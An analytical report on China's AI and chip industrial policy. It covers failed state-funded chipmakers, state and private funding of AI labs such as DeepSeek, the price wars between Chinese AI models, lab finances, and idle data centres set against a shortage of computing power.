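The share of a fund's companies that fail doesn't show by itself whether money was wasted. Venture capital investors expect most of their companies to fail and a few to make up the losses. Suppose a fund puts 1 billion yuan into each of ten chipmakers, and those that fail return nothing. The fund breaks even with eight failures if each success returns 5 billion yuan, but with only five if each returns 2 billion. A government can also accept a lower financial return if it values a domestic chip supply, though it should then ask whether it could have bought the same security for less.

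A better measure of waste is how much an investor loses after it could have known a project was failing. Venture investors often pay in stages and stop if a company misses its targets. Dongxihu could have limited its loss to 200 million yuan by refusing to pay more until the founders had paid their own share. Instead, HSMC received 15.3 billion yuan, almost all of it an avoidable loss. A phone call to TSMC could have exposed Bao before the district paid anything.

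GlobalFoundries in Chengdu looks more like an ordinary failed bet. It was an experienced chipmaker with a plausible plan, and another company later took over its building. Jiangsu Advanced Memory, the Huaian company in the failed rescue, had developed its own memory chips by 2019 before it ran out of money. An investor could reasonably have backed either one. A fraudulent project, by contrast, has almost no chance of success from the start, so funding more of them doesn't make a success like CXMT more likely.

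Chinese officials now want investors to be more patient. In July 2026 the chairman of a state investment firm argued in the party's main theoretical journal for funds that accept more risk and wait longer for returns (Feng 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds*). CXMT supports his case, since it was still making losses nine years after it began. But patience also gives a fraud like HSMC more time to spend public money. After HSMC collapsed, the national planning agency warned that it would hold the backers of failed projects responsible for large losses. Officials who expect blame for every loss have a reason to avoid risky projects or hide losses, so it would make more sense to punish them for failing to check the founders.

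## How far do China's AI labs depend on the state?

China's best-funded AI labs get most of their money from founders, technology companies and private investors, so they depend less on state funding than the chipmakers did. State investors own just under 5% of DeepSeek, while the Big Fund alone owns more than 23% of the memory-chip maker YMTC. But the state's share of new investment is rising, and the state has ways to control the labs without owning shares.

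### How state money replaced foreign money

Foreign venture capital paid for much of China's internet industry. By Leia Wang's figures, deals that included foreign investors fell from 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture investment in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. As relations with the United States worsened, many foreign firms left or split off their Chinese businesses before an American order restricting investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing took effect in January 2025. Dollar funds' share of Chinese venture fundraising fell from nearly 14% in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025.

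Private Chinese investors could not fill the funding gap. New financial rules in 2018 had restricted their largest source of money, and in 2021 regulators began a crackdown on technology companies, starting with a fine of 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for Alibaba. Listing in New York became impractical, which left investors with fewer ways to sell their shares. In 2024 venture funds raised less than in almost any year of the past decade, and 82% of the new money came from the state.

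That 82% is a share of the money going into venture funds and doesn't measure who owns the labs. It leaves out any shares that a company such as Tencent buys in a lab with its own cash.

The government has since created two large national funds. In January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip export controls, two ministries set up a 60 billion yuan national AI fund. It invests in young companies across the industry, from suppliers of data and computing power to makers of robots and self-driving cars. A 100 billion yuan national venture fund followed within a year. Its regional funds have made more than 25 investments, but these include companies in chips, quantum technology and medicines as well as AI. DeepSeek raised more in October 2026 than either fund has in total.

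### Who pays for the labs

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can pay for AI with money from their other businesses. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, although not all of it went into AI. That total was larger than DeepSeek's October funding round. Large companies also finance the start-ups. Tencent, for example, has put 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek.

The other start-ups rely more on outside investors. Z.ai and MiniMax can sell new shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and Moonshot has reportedly filed to list there too. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) put Moonshot's value at $30 billion in June. StepFun halted its own listing after the corruption case in Shanghai.

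### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, because its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund paid for its research. It then raised about 51 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang, 10 billion from Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker CATL and about 1 billion from the national AI fund. In October it raised another 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors.

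The Information reports that state investors' share rose from 2% in DeepSeek's first round to 27% in its second. These are shares of the money raised, not of the company, since a 27% stake would have cost about 166 billion yuan, more than all investors together paid in October.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' share of that money | 2% | 27% |
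| Amount from state investors | About 1 billion yuan | About 28.5 billion yuan |
| Value of DeepSeek after the round | 338 to 400 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
| Share of DeepSeek that state investors bought | About 0.3% | 4.6% |

The company register supports this reading. Most of the October investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*). *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists what each investor contributed. China Mobile and Citic Securities provided 7.7% each, a fund linked to China Life 4.8% and China Telecom 2.9%. Two investors linked to the state-owned investment bank CICC and one linked to SMIC bring the total to about 26.5%. Adding 1 billion yuan from the national AI fund, which isn't on the list, brings the state's share of the round to 27%.

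The true share may be somewhat higher, because private venture funds often invest state money. But most of the state investors are large businesses that may simply want a profit or a partner in AI. The national AI fund, which exists to carry out industrial policy, supplied less than 1% of the October money.

DeepSeek could probably have managed without state money. It first set out to raise 50 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026), and non-state investors ended up providing about 77 billion. DeepSeek raised its target partly because Nvidia servers were getting more expensive and partly to have reserves if an AI bubble burst.

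### What control Liang keeps

Liang owns 99% of the company that manages the investors' partnership, so he makes the partnership's decisions. Tencent paid 10 billion yuan in October for about 9.6% of the partnership, which gives Tencent a claim on roughly 1.65% of DeepSeek but no votes. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts Liang's own holding in DeepSeek at 67.42% after the round.

DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿* reports that founder Liang Wenfeng raised his direct stake from 1% to 34% before DeepSeek let in outside investors in June, which left him with 84.29% of the company including his indirect holdings. The June investors agreed to keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek lists sooner.

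The national AI fund got better terms. It bought its June shares directly and received votes, so press reports that Liang has 100% of the votes can't be exactly right. Its absence from the October partnership suggests it bought directly again, but its two investments total only about 0.4% of DeepSeek.

Investors who asked for other concessions in October mostly did not get them, and one state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through the partnership. DeepSeek could turn investors away, whereas weaker start-ups often have to promise local reinvestment or accept buy-back clauses to get state money.

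### Can the stock market replace state money?

A lab with a high share price can raise a lot of money without giving up much of the company. Z.ai sold its shares for HK$116.2 each when it listed in January 2026, and they closed at HK$1,754 on 2 July, according to Yicai. Selling enough new shares to increase its 446 million by 1% would have raised about HK$0.5 billion at the listing price and HK$7.8 billion at the July price. Z.ai has applied to raise 15 billion yuan on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies, and MiniMax also plans a mainland listing.

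These prices are unstable because few of the shares trade. 财新's *解禁期临近 智谱、MiniMax两周时间股价接近腰斩* (2026) reports that both companies lost nearly half their value in two weeks around the start of June. Z.ai's shares then almost tripled in six trading days. 财联社's *港股AI双雄遭空头伏击，7月迎超千亿港元解禁潮* (2026) attributes this partly to mainland investors, who had just gained access to the shares and bought more than HK$5 billion worth in two weeks. Chan's *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (2026) reports that early investors became free to sell $11.5 billion of shares in the two companies in July. MiniMax was more exposed to selling because about 34% of its shares were released at once, compared with less than 6% of Z.ai's.

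Chinese technology shares then fell across the market. By late October the STAR50, an index of leading AI and chip companies on the STAR Market, had dropped 40% in less than four months and lost about $480 billion in value, according to a Reuters analysis published in The Straits Times, *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). The robot maker Unitree had lost half its value since listing in August. Reuters found no single trigger, but traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the risk that the United States and others would ban Chinese equipment from data centres. Even after the fall, the index traded at about 100 times its companies' yearly earnings, compared with 30 for the American Nasdaq 100.

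The fall could affect how labs raise money, even though the index doesn't include Z.ai or MiniMax, which trade in Hong Kong. Hong Hao, a fund manager in Hong Kong, told Reuters that the fall would stop many companies from listing. DeepSeek, which has hired Citic Securities to prepare a STAR Market listing, can wait. A lab that needs money soon might have to turn to state funds or a large technology company.

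The stock market is not fully independent of the state either. Beijing has encouraged savers to buy shares, partly to finance AI, and state-backed investors sold shares during the rally to restrain prices. One small investor told Reuters that he had bought shares because companies such as Unitree seemed to have official support.

### Does state investment lead or follow private investors?

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared government and private venture funds across China's AI industry. Of the companies that received money from both, 71% got the government's money first, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. Private funds were especially likely to follow when a company's hometown government had backed it despite a weak record.

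Government funds invested in more parts of the country than private funds did, including poorer regions, and chose companies that had produced less software. Those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. This looks better than what Branstetter and colleagues found for ordinary cash subsidies, whose recipients tended to fall further behind. But small companies can have high growth rates without achieving much. A company that goes from two software products to four has doubled its output, while one that goes from 20 to 25 has grown by only a quarter despite adding more products.

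Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors follow government investment partly because a local government may know things about a company that distant investors do not. Private investors might also expect a company with a government shareholder to receive contracts or protection. In the first case the state is helping investors find good companies, while in the second it may be making mediocre ones look safe. It remains unclear whether the results justify the cost.

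DeepSeek fits neither version. Its founder funded it first, private companies supplied most of the outside money in June, and large state investors followed in October, when its success was already obvious. The study's pattern may better describe the hundreds of smaller companies that never reach the frontier.

### Support that doesn't involve shares

Computing vouchers matter much more to a new company than to a leading lab. The largest voucher Hangzhou has offered, worth $1.1 million, is less than 0.01% of what DeepSeek raised in October. For a start-up with a few million dollars, the same voucher could determine whether it can train a model at all. Vouchers therefore work much like the entry subsidies in shipbuilding and are more likely to increase the number of small AI companies than to keep a frontier lab in business.

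Cheap electricity helps labs of every size train and run their models. Public contracts seem less important for DeepSeek, which gets most of its revenue from businesses and developers who pay to use its models, and for MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue abroad. That could change, because public procurement rules now favour domestic software.

State-owned companies can also offer computing infrastructure, which is scarcer than money. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek preferred state-backed investors who could provide it over investors who could offer only capital. China Mobile and China Telecom run large data centres, so their 11 billion yuan may be worth more to DeepSeek than the same amount from a venture fund.

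### Control without ownership

Beijing can decide what a lab sells, where it buys chips and who may own it, even if the state holds no shares in the lab. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

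The clearest recent example is Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents. Meta bought it for $2 billion in December 2025, and in April 2026 Chinese regulators ordered the companies to undo the deal. Lin writes that China had never before used its security review of foreign investment to reverse a completed purchase. Founders now know they may not be able to sell to an American company, so Chinese investors and stock markets matter more to them.

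Beijing also blocks companies from buying some advanced American chips that they could legally import, and steers them towards Huawei's. DeepSeek has adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. This policy helps China's chip industry but holds back the labs, at least while Huawei's chips are less capable. Carmakers in the 2010s rarely faced such a conflict, since battery and car subsidies mostly helped the same companies.

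The state doesn't always use its power. It softened its 2023 rules for generative AI after companies objected, and it left most of the labs alone for several years. But in 2020 it cancelled the $37 billion listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, ten days after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticised regulators. Liang's control of DeepSeek's votes would give him little protection from a similar order.

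### Market rivalry or state direction?

David Lin, a former CIA analyst, argues that China's progress in AI is driven "as much by market forces as by state direction". Labs undercut each other's prices and hire each other's researchers, and provinces back rival companies for their own reasons. Anhui's AI plan, for example, cites competition with other regions as its motive. Lin sees Beijing as improvising, because it wants the successful companies this rivalry produces but is also trying to restrain it.

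In *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, Gregory and Hammond give the state a larger role. They describe a central government that sets the direction and provinces that compete to carry it out. They also argue that Americans judge the AI contest with China by the wrong measures, such as test scores and the size of data centres. China became a rival in other industries by selling good-enough products very cheaply, and they expect it to surprise Americans in AI too.

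Lin agrees with Gregory and Hammond that provinces compete, but takes this as evidence that Beijing isn't fully in control. Gregory and Hammond treat it as the way Chinese industrial policy normally works. They disagree partly because they have different companies in mind. Nearly all provinces plan to build datasets or computing centres, which fits Gregory and Hammond's account, but only nine support general-purpose models. DeepSeek reached the frontier on hedge-fund money, which fits Lin's account.

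The funding rounds give mixed support to Lin's view that Beijing is now drawing the labs closer. In early June, he expected the national AI fund to lead DeepSeek's first round, but it supplied only 2% of the money. The October round fits his prediction better, although the state investors accepted Liang's terms.

If rivalry matters more than subsidies at the frontier, the labs could fight a price war even if state support ended, much as carmakers did when their buyer subsidy ended. Labs with wealthy parent companies or patient shareholders could also sell at a loss for years, and cutting local subsidies would do little to stop them.

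## Have Chinese AI models gone through the same kind of price war?

Chinese AI labs had a price war in 2024 and made another round of deep cuts in May and June 2026. The pattern differs from the one in solar panels and electric cars because the average list price in 2026 was still about double that of late 2025, while usage grew several times over. MiniMax and Z.ai, the two start-ups that publish accounts, charge more for their models than it costs to run them. They lose money because each spends more than twice its revenue on research and development.

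### The Hundred Model War

By mid-2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, China had at least 130 large language models, roughly 40% of the world's total, according to Leia Wang. The number of companies was probably lower, since one company can release several models. Chinese commentators called the rush the Hundred Model War. Many of the models were nearly identical, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, described the rush as a significant waste of computing power.

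The price war began in May 2024, when DeepSeek started charging one yuan (about $0.14) per million input tokens, the units of text a model reads. Lin writes that ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% later that month, and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. *中国大语言模型启动价格战* (Gartner, 2024) reports that several Chinese companies had cut their prices by more than 90% by August.

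Solar companies cut prices to keep new factories running. DeepSeek could cut its price because it had designed a more efficient model. The internet companies that responded also sell cloud computing, and Gartner expected cheaper models to gradually draw business customers from their own computers to the cloud. A company that loses money on a model can recover some of the loss by selling them cloud computing.

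Demand also grew much faster than it did for solar panels. *Tokens Are Becoming New Standard to Measure Tech Firm’s Competitiveness* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues) reports that Chinese models processed about 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026. That is a 1,400-fold increase, though it includes a lot of free use. *词元(Token)经济的内涵特征、基本规律与发展策略* (Ouyang and Huang, 2026) describes a loop in which lower costs lead to lower prices and more use, which spreads fixed costs over more tokens and lowers the cost per token again.

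### Cheap models got cheaper and the best ones got dearer

Prices rose in early 2026, but in late May DeepSeek cut the price of V4-Pro by 75%, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). Xiaomi then cut prices for its MiMo-V2.5 models by up to 99%. Jiang's *AI for less* (2026) reports that in June Tencent cut the price of one of its own models by nearly 70% and MiniMax halved the price of its new M3. Half-price offers from Alibaba and ByteDance that month were smaller than they looked, because Alibaba's deal on Qwen3.7-Max was a shopping festival promotion and ByteDance's video model was a "Mini" version of an existing one.

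The most capable models became more expensive. Moonshot charges $15 (about 100 yuan) per million output tokens for Kimi K3, 17 times as much as DeepSeek charges for V4-Pro. DeepSeek also introduced higher prices for peak hours. Z.ai raised its prices three times, and its average price for developers roughly doubled between the start of 2026 and late August, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Over the same period, its customers' token use grew more than 40-fold.

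*China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) reports that businesses are starting to use expensive models for complex work and cheap ones for repetitive tasks. That lets a lab raise prices at the top of the market while others cut them at the bottom. But a high price for a given level of quality doesn't last long. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash, which it says outperforms GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price. Customers satisfied with GLM-5.2 could therefore pay much less for similar results, even though Z.ai's average price was rising.

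### What the official price index measures

The best-known evidence that prices have recovered comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy. The average price it reports for Chinese models rose from 6.8 yuan (presumably per million tokens) in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026. Typical foreign models released in 2026 averaged 117.8 yuan, almost nine times as much.

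The Paper reports that labs charge in different ways, so CAICT converts their prices to a common basis before averaging them. CAICT also runs a service that monitors more than 100 models on over 30 platforms in China and abroad, according to Economic Information Daily's *全国首个Token服务性能监测平台发布* (2026).

An average of list prices can double without any company raising its price. Suppose the market has two models, each costing 7 yuan per million tokens, and a lab launches a better one at 26 yuan. If the average counts each model equally, it rises from 7 to 13.3 yuan, although customers of the old models still pay 7.

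The models have also improved. Chinese models produced an average of 78 tokens a second in August 2026, up from 38 in 2025. Almost 96% of the models that CAICT monitored could handle at least 200,000 tokens at once, up from less than 20% at the end of 2025. Some of the price increase therefore reflects faster models that can work with longer documents.

### Why users pay something else

Few customers pay CAICT's average price. In *词元该如何定价？* (2026), Wang Yuntao, a senior engineer at the academy, explains why bills are hard to compare. One model may divide a sentence into several times as many tokens as another. A model also processes the whole conversation again for each reply, so a long exchange costs more with every turn. When journalists gave one model the same arithmetic puzzle on several platforms, its token use varied up to tenfold.

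Discounts for repeated text can make an even larger difference. A platform can store text it has already processed, a technique called caching, and charge much less when a customer sends it again. Suppose new text costs 4 yuan per million tokens and stored text costs 0.4 yuan. If 90% of a customer's text is already stored, a million tokens should cost 0.76 yuan. Wang Yuntao writes that some providers reuse 90% of the text but bill as though they had reused only 10%. That would raise the bill in this example to 3.64 yuan.

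Other customers pay far less than list prices. People's Daily reports that in May 2026 China Telecom sold households monthly packages of 10 million to 80 million tokens for 9.9 to 49.9 yuan, which works out at 0.62 to 0.99 yuan per million tokens. Shanghai's economy and information technology commission (2026) offers companies publicly funded vouchers towards the cost of using other companies' models.

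Z.ai's figures also suggest that many of its tokens sell for less than the list price. Its API business, which sells developers access to its models, was earning just under $50 million a year in late 2025. If usage grew 40-fold and customers paid twice as much per token, its annualised revenue would have reached nearly $4 billion by August. Huxiu put the combined annualised revenue of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot at only about $2 billion that month. Subscriptions, stored text and free trials could account for much of the gap.

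### Is a low price a loss?

A low token price can come from lower costs or from selling at a loss. Comparing what a customer pays for a finished task with what that task costs the lab helps distinguish the two. The customer pays the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task needs, so a model with a higher token price can be cheaper to use if it needs fewer attempts.

Z.ai's GLM models show how much the cost of completing a task can differ from the token price. Between GLM-4.6 in September 2025 and GLM-5.3 in August 2026, their score on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis rose from 32 to 60, while the cost per test task stayed at about $0.20. GLM-5.3-Flash, which uses a newer design, costs $0.045 per task.

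These are costs to the customer, so they can't show whether Z.ai makes a profit. For that it matters what Z.ai spends on running the models. The main costs are electricity and the wear on AI chips, which lose their value within a few years. There are several ways to reduce both:

- A model can use only part of itself for each token. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters but uses 18 billion at a time, or about 6%. By UBS estimates that Li cites, some American models use 15 to 30%.
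- A data centre can keep its chips busier. UBS estimates that leading Chinese providers use more than 70% of their chips' capacity, compared with 40 to 50% across the industry. Going from 45% to 70% reduces the chip cost of each token by about a third.
- A provider can process many customers' requests together and reuse stored text.

Z.ai says it has cut its cost per token by 80% since the start of 2026, partly by running its models on more than 100,000 Chinese chips. That saving can't have applied to most of what it sold in the first half of the year. In 2025 its API business spent about 81 yuan for every 100 yuan of sales. With costs down 80% and prices doubled, it would have spent about 16 yuan for every 201 yuan of sales, a gross margin of 92%, but the actual margin was 24.6%. Perhaps the savings came late in the period or applied only to some models, and subscribers may have used a lot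 of tokens for a fixed fee.

DeepSeek is harder to judge because it does not publish accounts. A technician at another company told Global Times that V4 needs 27% of the computing power of DeepSeek's previous generation. V4-Pro already had that advantage before DeepSeek cut its price by 75%, so the advantage does not explain the cut by itself. DeepSeek may have found further savings, started with a high profit margin or decided to accept a loss.

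An industry insider also told Global Times that DeepSeek's price was close to the cost of electricity alone. If so, DeepSeek would be losing money, because the price wouldn't cover the cost of chips. But the newspaper's figure of 0.025 yuan per million tokens applies only to stored input. Output from V4-Pro costs about 6 yuan per million tokens, more than 200 times as much, so the insider's claim depends heavily on which tokens they meant.

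### The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai

| First half of 2026 | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $117 million | 954 million yuan ($142 million) |
| Growth from a year earlier | 283% | 400% |
| Gross margin | 17.9% | 26.4% |
| Gross margin a year earlier | 12.1% | 50.0% |
| Research and development | $297 million | 2.13 billion yuan ($317 million) |
| Adjusted loss | $293 million | 1.96 billion yuan ($292 million) |

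Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service, which for a lab is mostly the cost of running its models. It does not subtract most of the cost of training them, which labs record as research and development. The adjusted loss includes that spending but excludes some accounting items, such as shares given to staff as pay.

The margin on Z.ai's API business rose from about zero in the first half of 2025 to 24.6% a year later, which doesn't fit Lin's claim that price wars are destroying margins across the industry. The company's overall margin fell because it moved away from the more profitable business of installing models on customers' own computers.

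MiniMax fits Lin's description better. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) credits more efficient infrastructure for raising its margin to 17.9%, from 12.1% in the first half of 2025. But the company's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a margin of 25.4% for all of 2025, which implies about 34% in the second half, so the margin fell by almost half in the next six months. The June price cut came too late to explain much of this fall. A more likely reason is that MiniMax now earns most of its money from developers, who may be less profitable than users of its apps.

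MiniMax had $1.32 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June, enough to cover these losses for a little over two years at the same rate. Its founder, Yan Junjie, said that annualised revenue had passed $800 million in August, Yicai reports. At a margin of 17.9%, that would leave $143 million a year for research and development, which cost almost $600 million a year. To cover the full cost, MiniMax would need either a margin of about 74% or much higher sales.

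Yan plans to cut the cost of running the next model, M3.1, to a third of what M3 cost at launch, and then lower the price. If M3's margin matched the company average, that saving would let MiniMax halve the price and still raise its margin to about 45%. A 50% price cut alone would not show whether MiniMax had achieved the saving.

A lab that stopped training would soon have nothing worth selling. Z.ai released six versions of its main model in about 11 months, and the Flash version made GLM-5.2 look overpriced almost immediately. If labs need new models that often just to keep their customers, training is a necessary cost, like running the model, rather than an optional investment. Both companies sell far below the combined cost. By that standard they are in a costly form of involution, even though most of the spending goes into research instead of price cuts.

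### Who has left the market?

Nobody seems to have published a full account of what happened to the makers of the 130 models. Leia Wang writes that many of them have raised money at lower valuations, changed their business or closed. She also cites a figure of about 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years, but very few of those can have made their own language models. Lin puts the number of AI companies in China at about 5,100, so the two figures must be based on very different definitions.

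The best-known start-ups have mostly survived, but two have stopped competing in general-purpose models. Baichuan turned to medicine, and 01.AI now builds AI systems for businesses, partly with other labs' models. Wang Yuntao counted more than 50 mainstream providers of language models in August 2026, though that may include platforms that only run other companies' models.

Open weights make it easier for an AI company to stop training models without shutting down. A company that can't afford to train a competitive model can download someone else's and sell a service based on it. A failed carmaker doesn't have this option, because it can't copy BYD's latest car as easily as an AI company can download a model.

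But open weights also limit what the original lab can charge. Any platform with enough chips can sell access to a lab's open model, and CAICT found that some run these models noticeably faster than the labs' own services. Speeds for the same model differed almost twofold between platforms. If the lab charges much more than it costs to run the model, customers can go elsewhere. The lab has to earn its profit before others catch up, which is another reason to release new models quickly.

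Z.ai and MiniMax used to have quite different customers, but they also changed their businesses and now compete directly. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai earned 85% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, while MiniMax earned 70% from its own apps. A year later, Z.ai earned 86.5% of its revenue from its API business, and MiniMax earned 63% from a similar business.

### Giveaways and the regulators

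Consumers have paid even less than developers. Baidu stopped charging for its chatbot in 2025, and ordinary conversations with most Chinese chatbots are free. During the Spring Festival in 2026, AI apps gave away money in digital "red packets". iiMedia's *2026年中国词元经济产业链全景分析报告* (2026) lists these giveaways among the year's biggest AI crazes. In June ByteDance offered rebates to users of Coze, its platform for AI agents.

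Giveaways can pay off if users stay and later buy a subscription or another of the company's services, so they suit ByteDance or Alibaba better than a start-up. They also put pressure on start-ups' consumer apps without affecting the API prices that CAICT measures.

The anti-involution campaign covers AI as well as manufacturing, but has few tools specifically for AI prices. The proposed change to the Price Law would leave regulators to decide what counts as a lab's cost. Z.ai's API business would pass a test based on the cost of running its models but fail one that also included all its research costs. Polysilicon makers have an industry accounting standard for deciding which costs to count, while CAICT's standard for AI services covers speed, delay and reliability, not costs.

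### How far does the pattern fit?

| Stage | Solar panels | Electric cars | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush of new producers | During the boom after 2020 | About 500 ventures registered, 2015–2019 | At least 130 models by mid-2023 |
| Deep price cuts | Panel prices fell by about two-thirds after 2022 | Repeated cuts since October 2022 | Cuts of more than 90% in 2024, and more in 2026 |
| Losses | All six main makers | Some makers; industry margin 3.3% | Both listed start-ups, because of research spending |
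| Closures | More than 40 companies failed, delisted or sold themselves | About 400 ventures | No full count; two of six leading start-ups stopped competing |
| Price recovery | A brief rise in polysilicon in 2025 and a partial one in 2026 | None clear so far | Average list price doubled in 2026 |

AI looks more like electric cars than solar panels. In both AI and electric cars, a rush of start-ups was followed by a price war in which large companies with other sources of income could last longest. The products also kept improving as they got cheaper. Leia Wang sees the same sequence and expects exports to follow. Exports have already begun. MiniMax earned 61% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, down from 72% a year earlier because its sales in China grew even faster than its sales abroad. Carmakers, by contrast, turned to exports while their home market was shrinking.

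Chinese AI has clearly not gone through one stage of the earlier price wars, a lasting glut of the product itself. A shortage of advanced chips limits how many tokens the labs can sell, so they have less reason to cut prices just to keep equipment busy. Polysilicon makers tried to raise prices by agreement while much of their capacity stood idle, whereas AI labs raised theirs while China's daily token use grew almost fourfold in six months, to about 500 trillion in June 2026.

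## Why does China have idle AI data centres and a shortage of computing power?

China has idle AI data centres because local governments and inexperienced investors built hundreds of them without securing good chips or customers. It also has a shortage of computing power because frontier labs need tens of thousands of advanced chips working together in one place, which most of the idle centres can't provide.

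### The glut and the shortage

Leia Wang reports that developers proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and TechRadar reports that at least 150 had opened by the end of 2024. A Reuters review of procurement documents, which Malay Mail (2025) republished, found that state investment in these centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Four people told Reuters that the centres were using only about 20 to 30% of their capacity. Developers cancelled 11 projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the following 18 months.

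Construction continued anyway, and by June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). It cites figures from CAICT, the state research academy, showing that customers used 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours AI centres offered in 2025, or 37%. A research institute at the server maker Inspur puts average use at about 30%.

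Meanwhile, AI labs can't get enough computing power. In remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said this shortage was the only thing keeping the company from training larger models, according to Jiemian's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026). Naslovi.net's *1 NVIDIA GB300 GPU = 4 Huawei Ascend 950 GPUs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek then had the equivalent of only 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. Liang estimated that China was 6 to 18 months behind the United States, mainly because it lacked computing power, according to Li's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (2026).

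Larger companies are also short of computing power. Alibaba's chief executive says its cloud business has almost no idle chips. In November 2026 a Tencent executive said demand for computing power was growing three times as fast as supply, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*.

### What a use rate measures

A data centre can have a low use rate because racks are empty, its chips have few jobs to run, or the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) describes a centre in western China planned for about 1,000 chips. Less than half of its racks held equipment, and the installed servers ran at less than 30% of capacity, so less than 15% of the planned capacity was in use. The centre cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run, or at least 200,000 yuan for each chip's worth of computing power in use.

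The same article criticises a widely repeated estimate that up to 80% of China's data centres may be idle. It says the estimate, which appeared in a JPMorgan report, mixes AI centres with ordinary ones that host websites and company software. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) also rejects the idea that China's data centres are simply empty. It accepts that vacancy is high, but finds that ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity.

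### Why labs can't use the idle centres

To train a large model, a lab divides the training text among its chips. Each chip calculates how the model's parameters should change, and the chips then combine their results before starting the next step. The slowest chip or connection therefore holds up all the others.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a lab is training a trillion-parameter model on 20,000 identical chips in one building. Each step takes 10 seconds to calculate the results and 1 second to combine them. At 2 bytes per parameter, the results come to 2,000 gigabytes.

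Now suppose the same chips are spread over ten cities, joined by lines that carry 50 gigabytes a second. Each site needs 40 seconds to send its results and another 40 to receive the combined version, so a step takes 91 seconds.

| How the 20,000 chips are arranged | Average time per step | Usable training power |
|---|---|---|
| One site, identical chips | 11 seconds | 100% |
| One site, but some chips are half as fast | 21 seconds | 52% |
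| Ten sites that combine results after every step | 91 seconds | 12% |
| Ten sites that combine results after every 20 steps | 15 seconds | 73% |

Spreading the chips over ten sites wastes 88% of their training power. One site working alone would take 101 seconds to do the same step, so the other nine add almost nothing. The lab can recover much of the loss by combining results less often, but the sites' copies of the model then diverge, so each step improves the model less. Faster connections between the sites and giving slower chips less work would also help.

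The work of running a finished model is much easier to divide, because each request needs only a few chips. But many centres were poorly suited even to that, because local governments planned them in 2023 and 2024 for training, while most companies turned out to want to adapt or run existing models. In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Amanda Liang (2026) also blames incompatible software and poor coordination between owners and customers.

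Many of the builders knew little about AI. MIT Technology Review (2025) describes a real estate contractor who moved into AI data centres in 2023, when an Nvidia H100 chip could sell for up to 200,000 yuan on the black market. In AIwire (2025), Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the RAND Corporation, blames "inexperienced players" for facilities that don't suit current needs. By 2025, some investors were trying to sell their centres at below-market prices.

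The industry's history also contributed. Everlyn and colleagues write that China's data centre industry developed by serving many small tenants, while American companies had spent years building huge campuses for a few very large ones. Training a frontier model requires one of these huge campuses.

### Moving west, limiting approvals and pooling

In 2022 the central government launched a plan called Eastern Data, Western Computing. It aimed to concentrate data centres in western regions, where energy is cheaper, and use them to serve customers in the east. By 2025, data was supposed to take no more than 20 milliseconds to travel between the data centres and these customers, but a project manager told Reuters that many facilities had missed this target. Many of the projects proposed in 2023 and 2024 weren't in the west.

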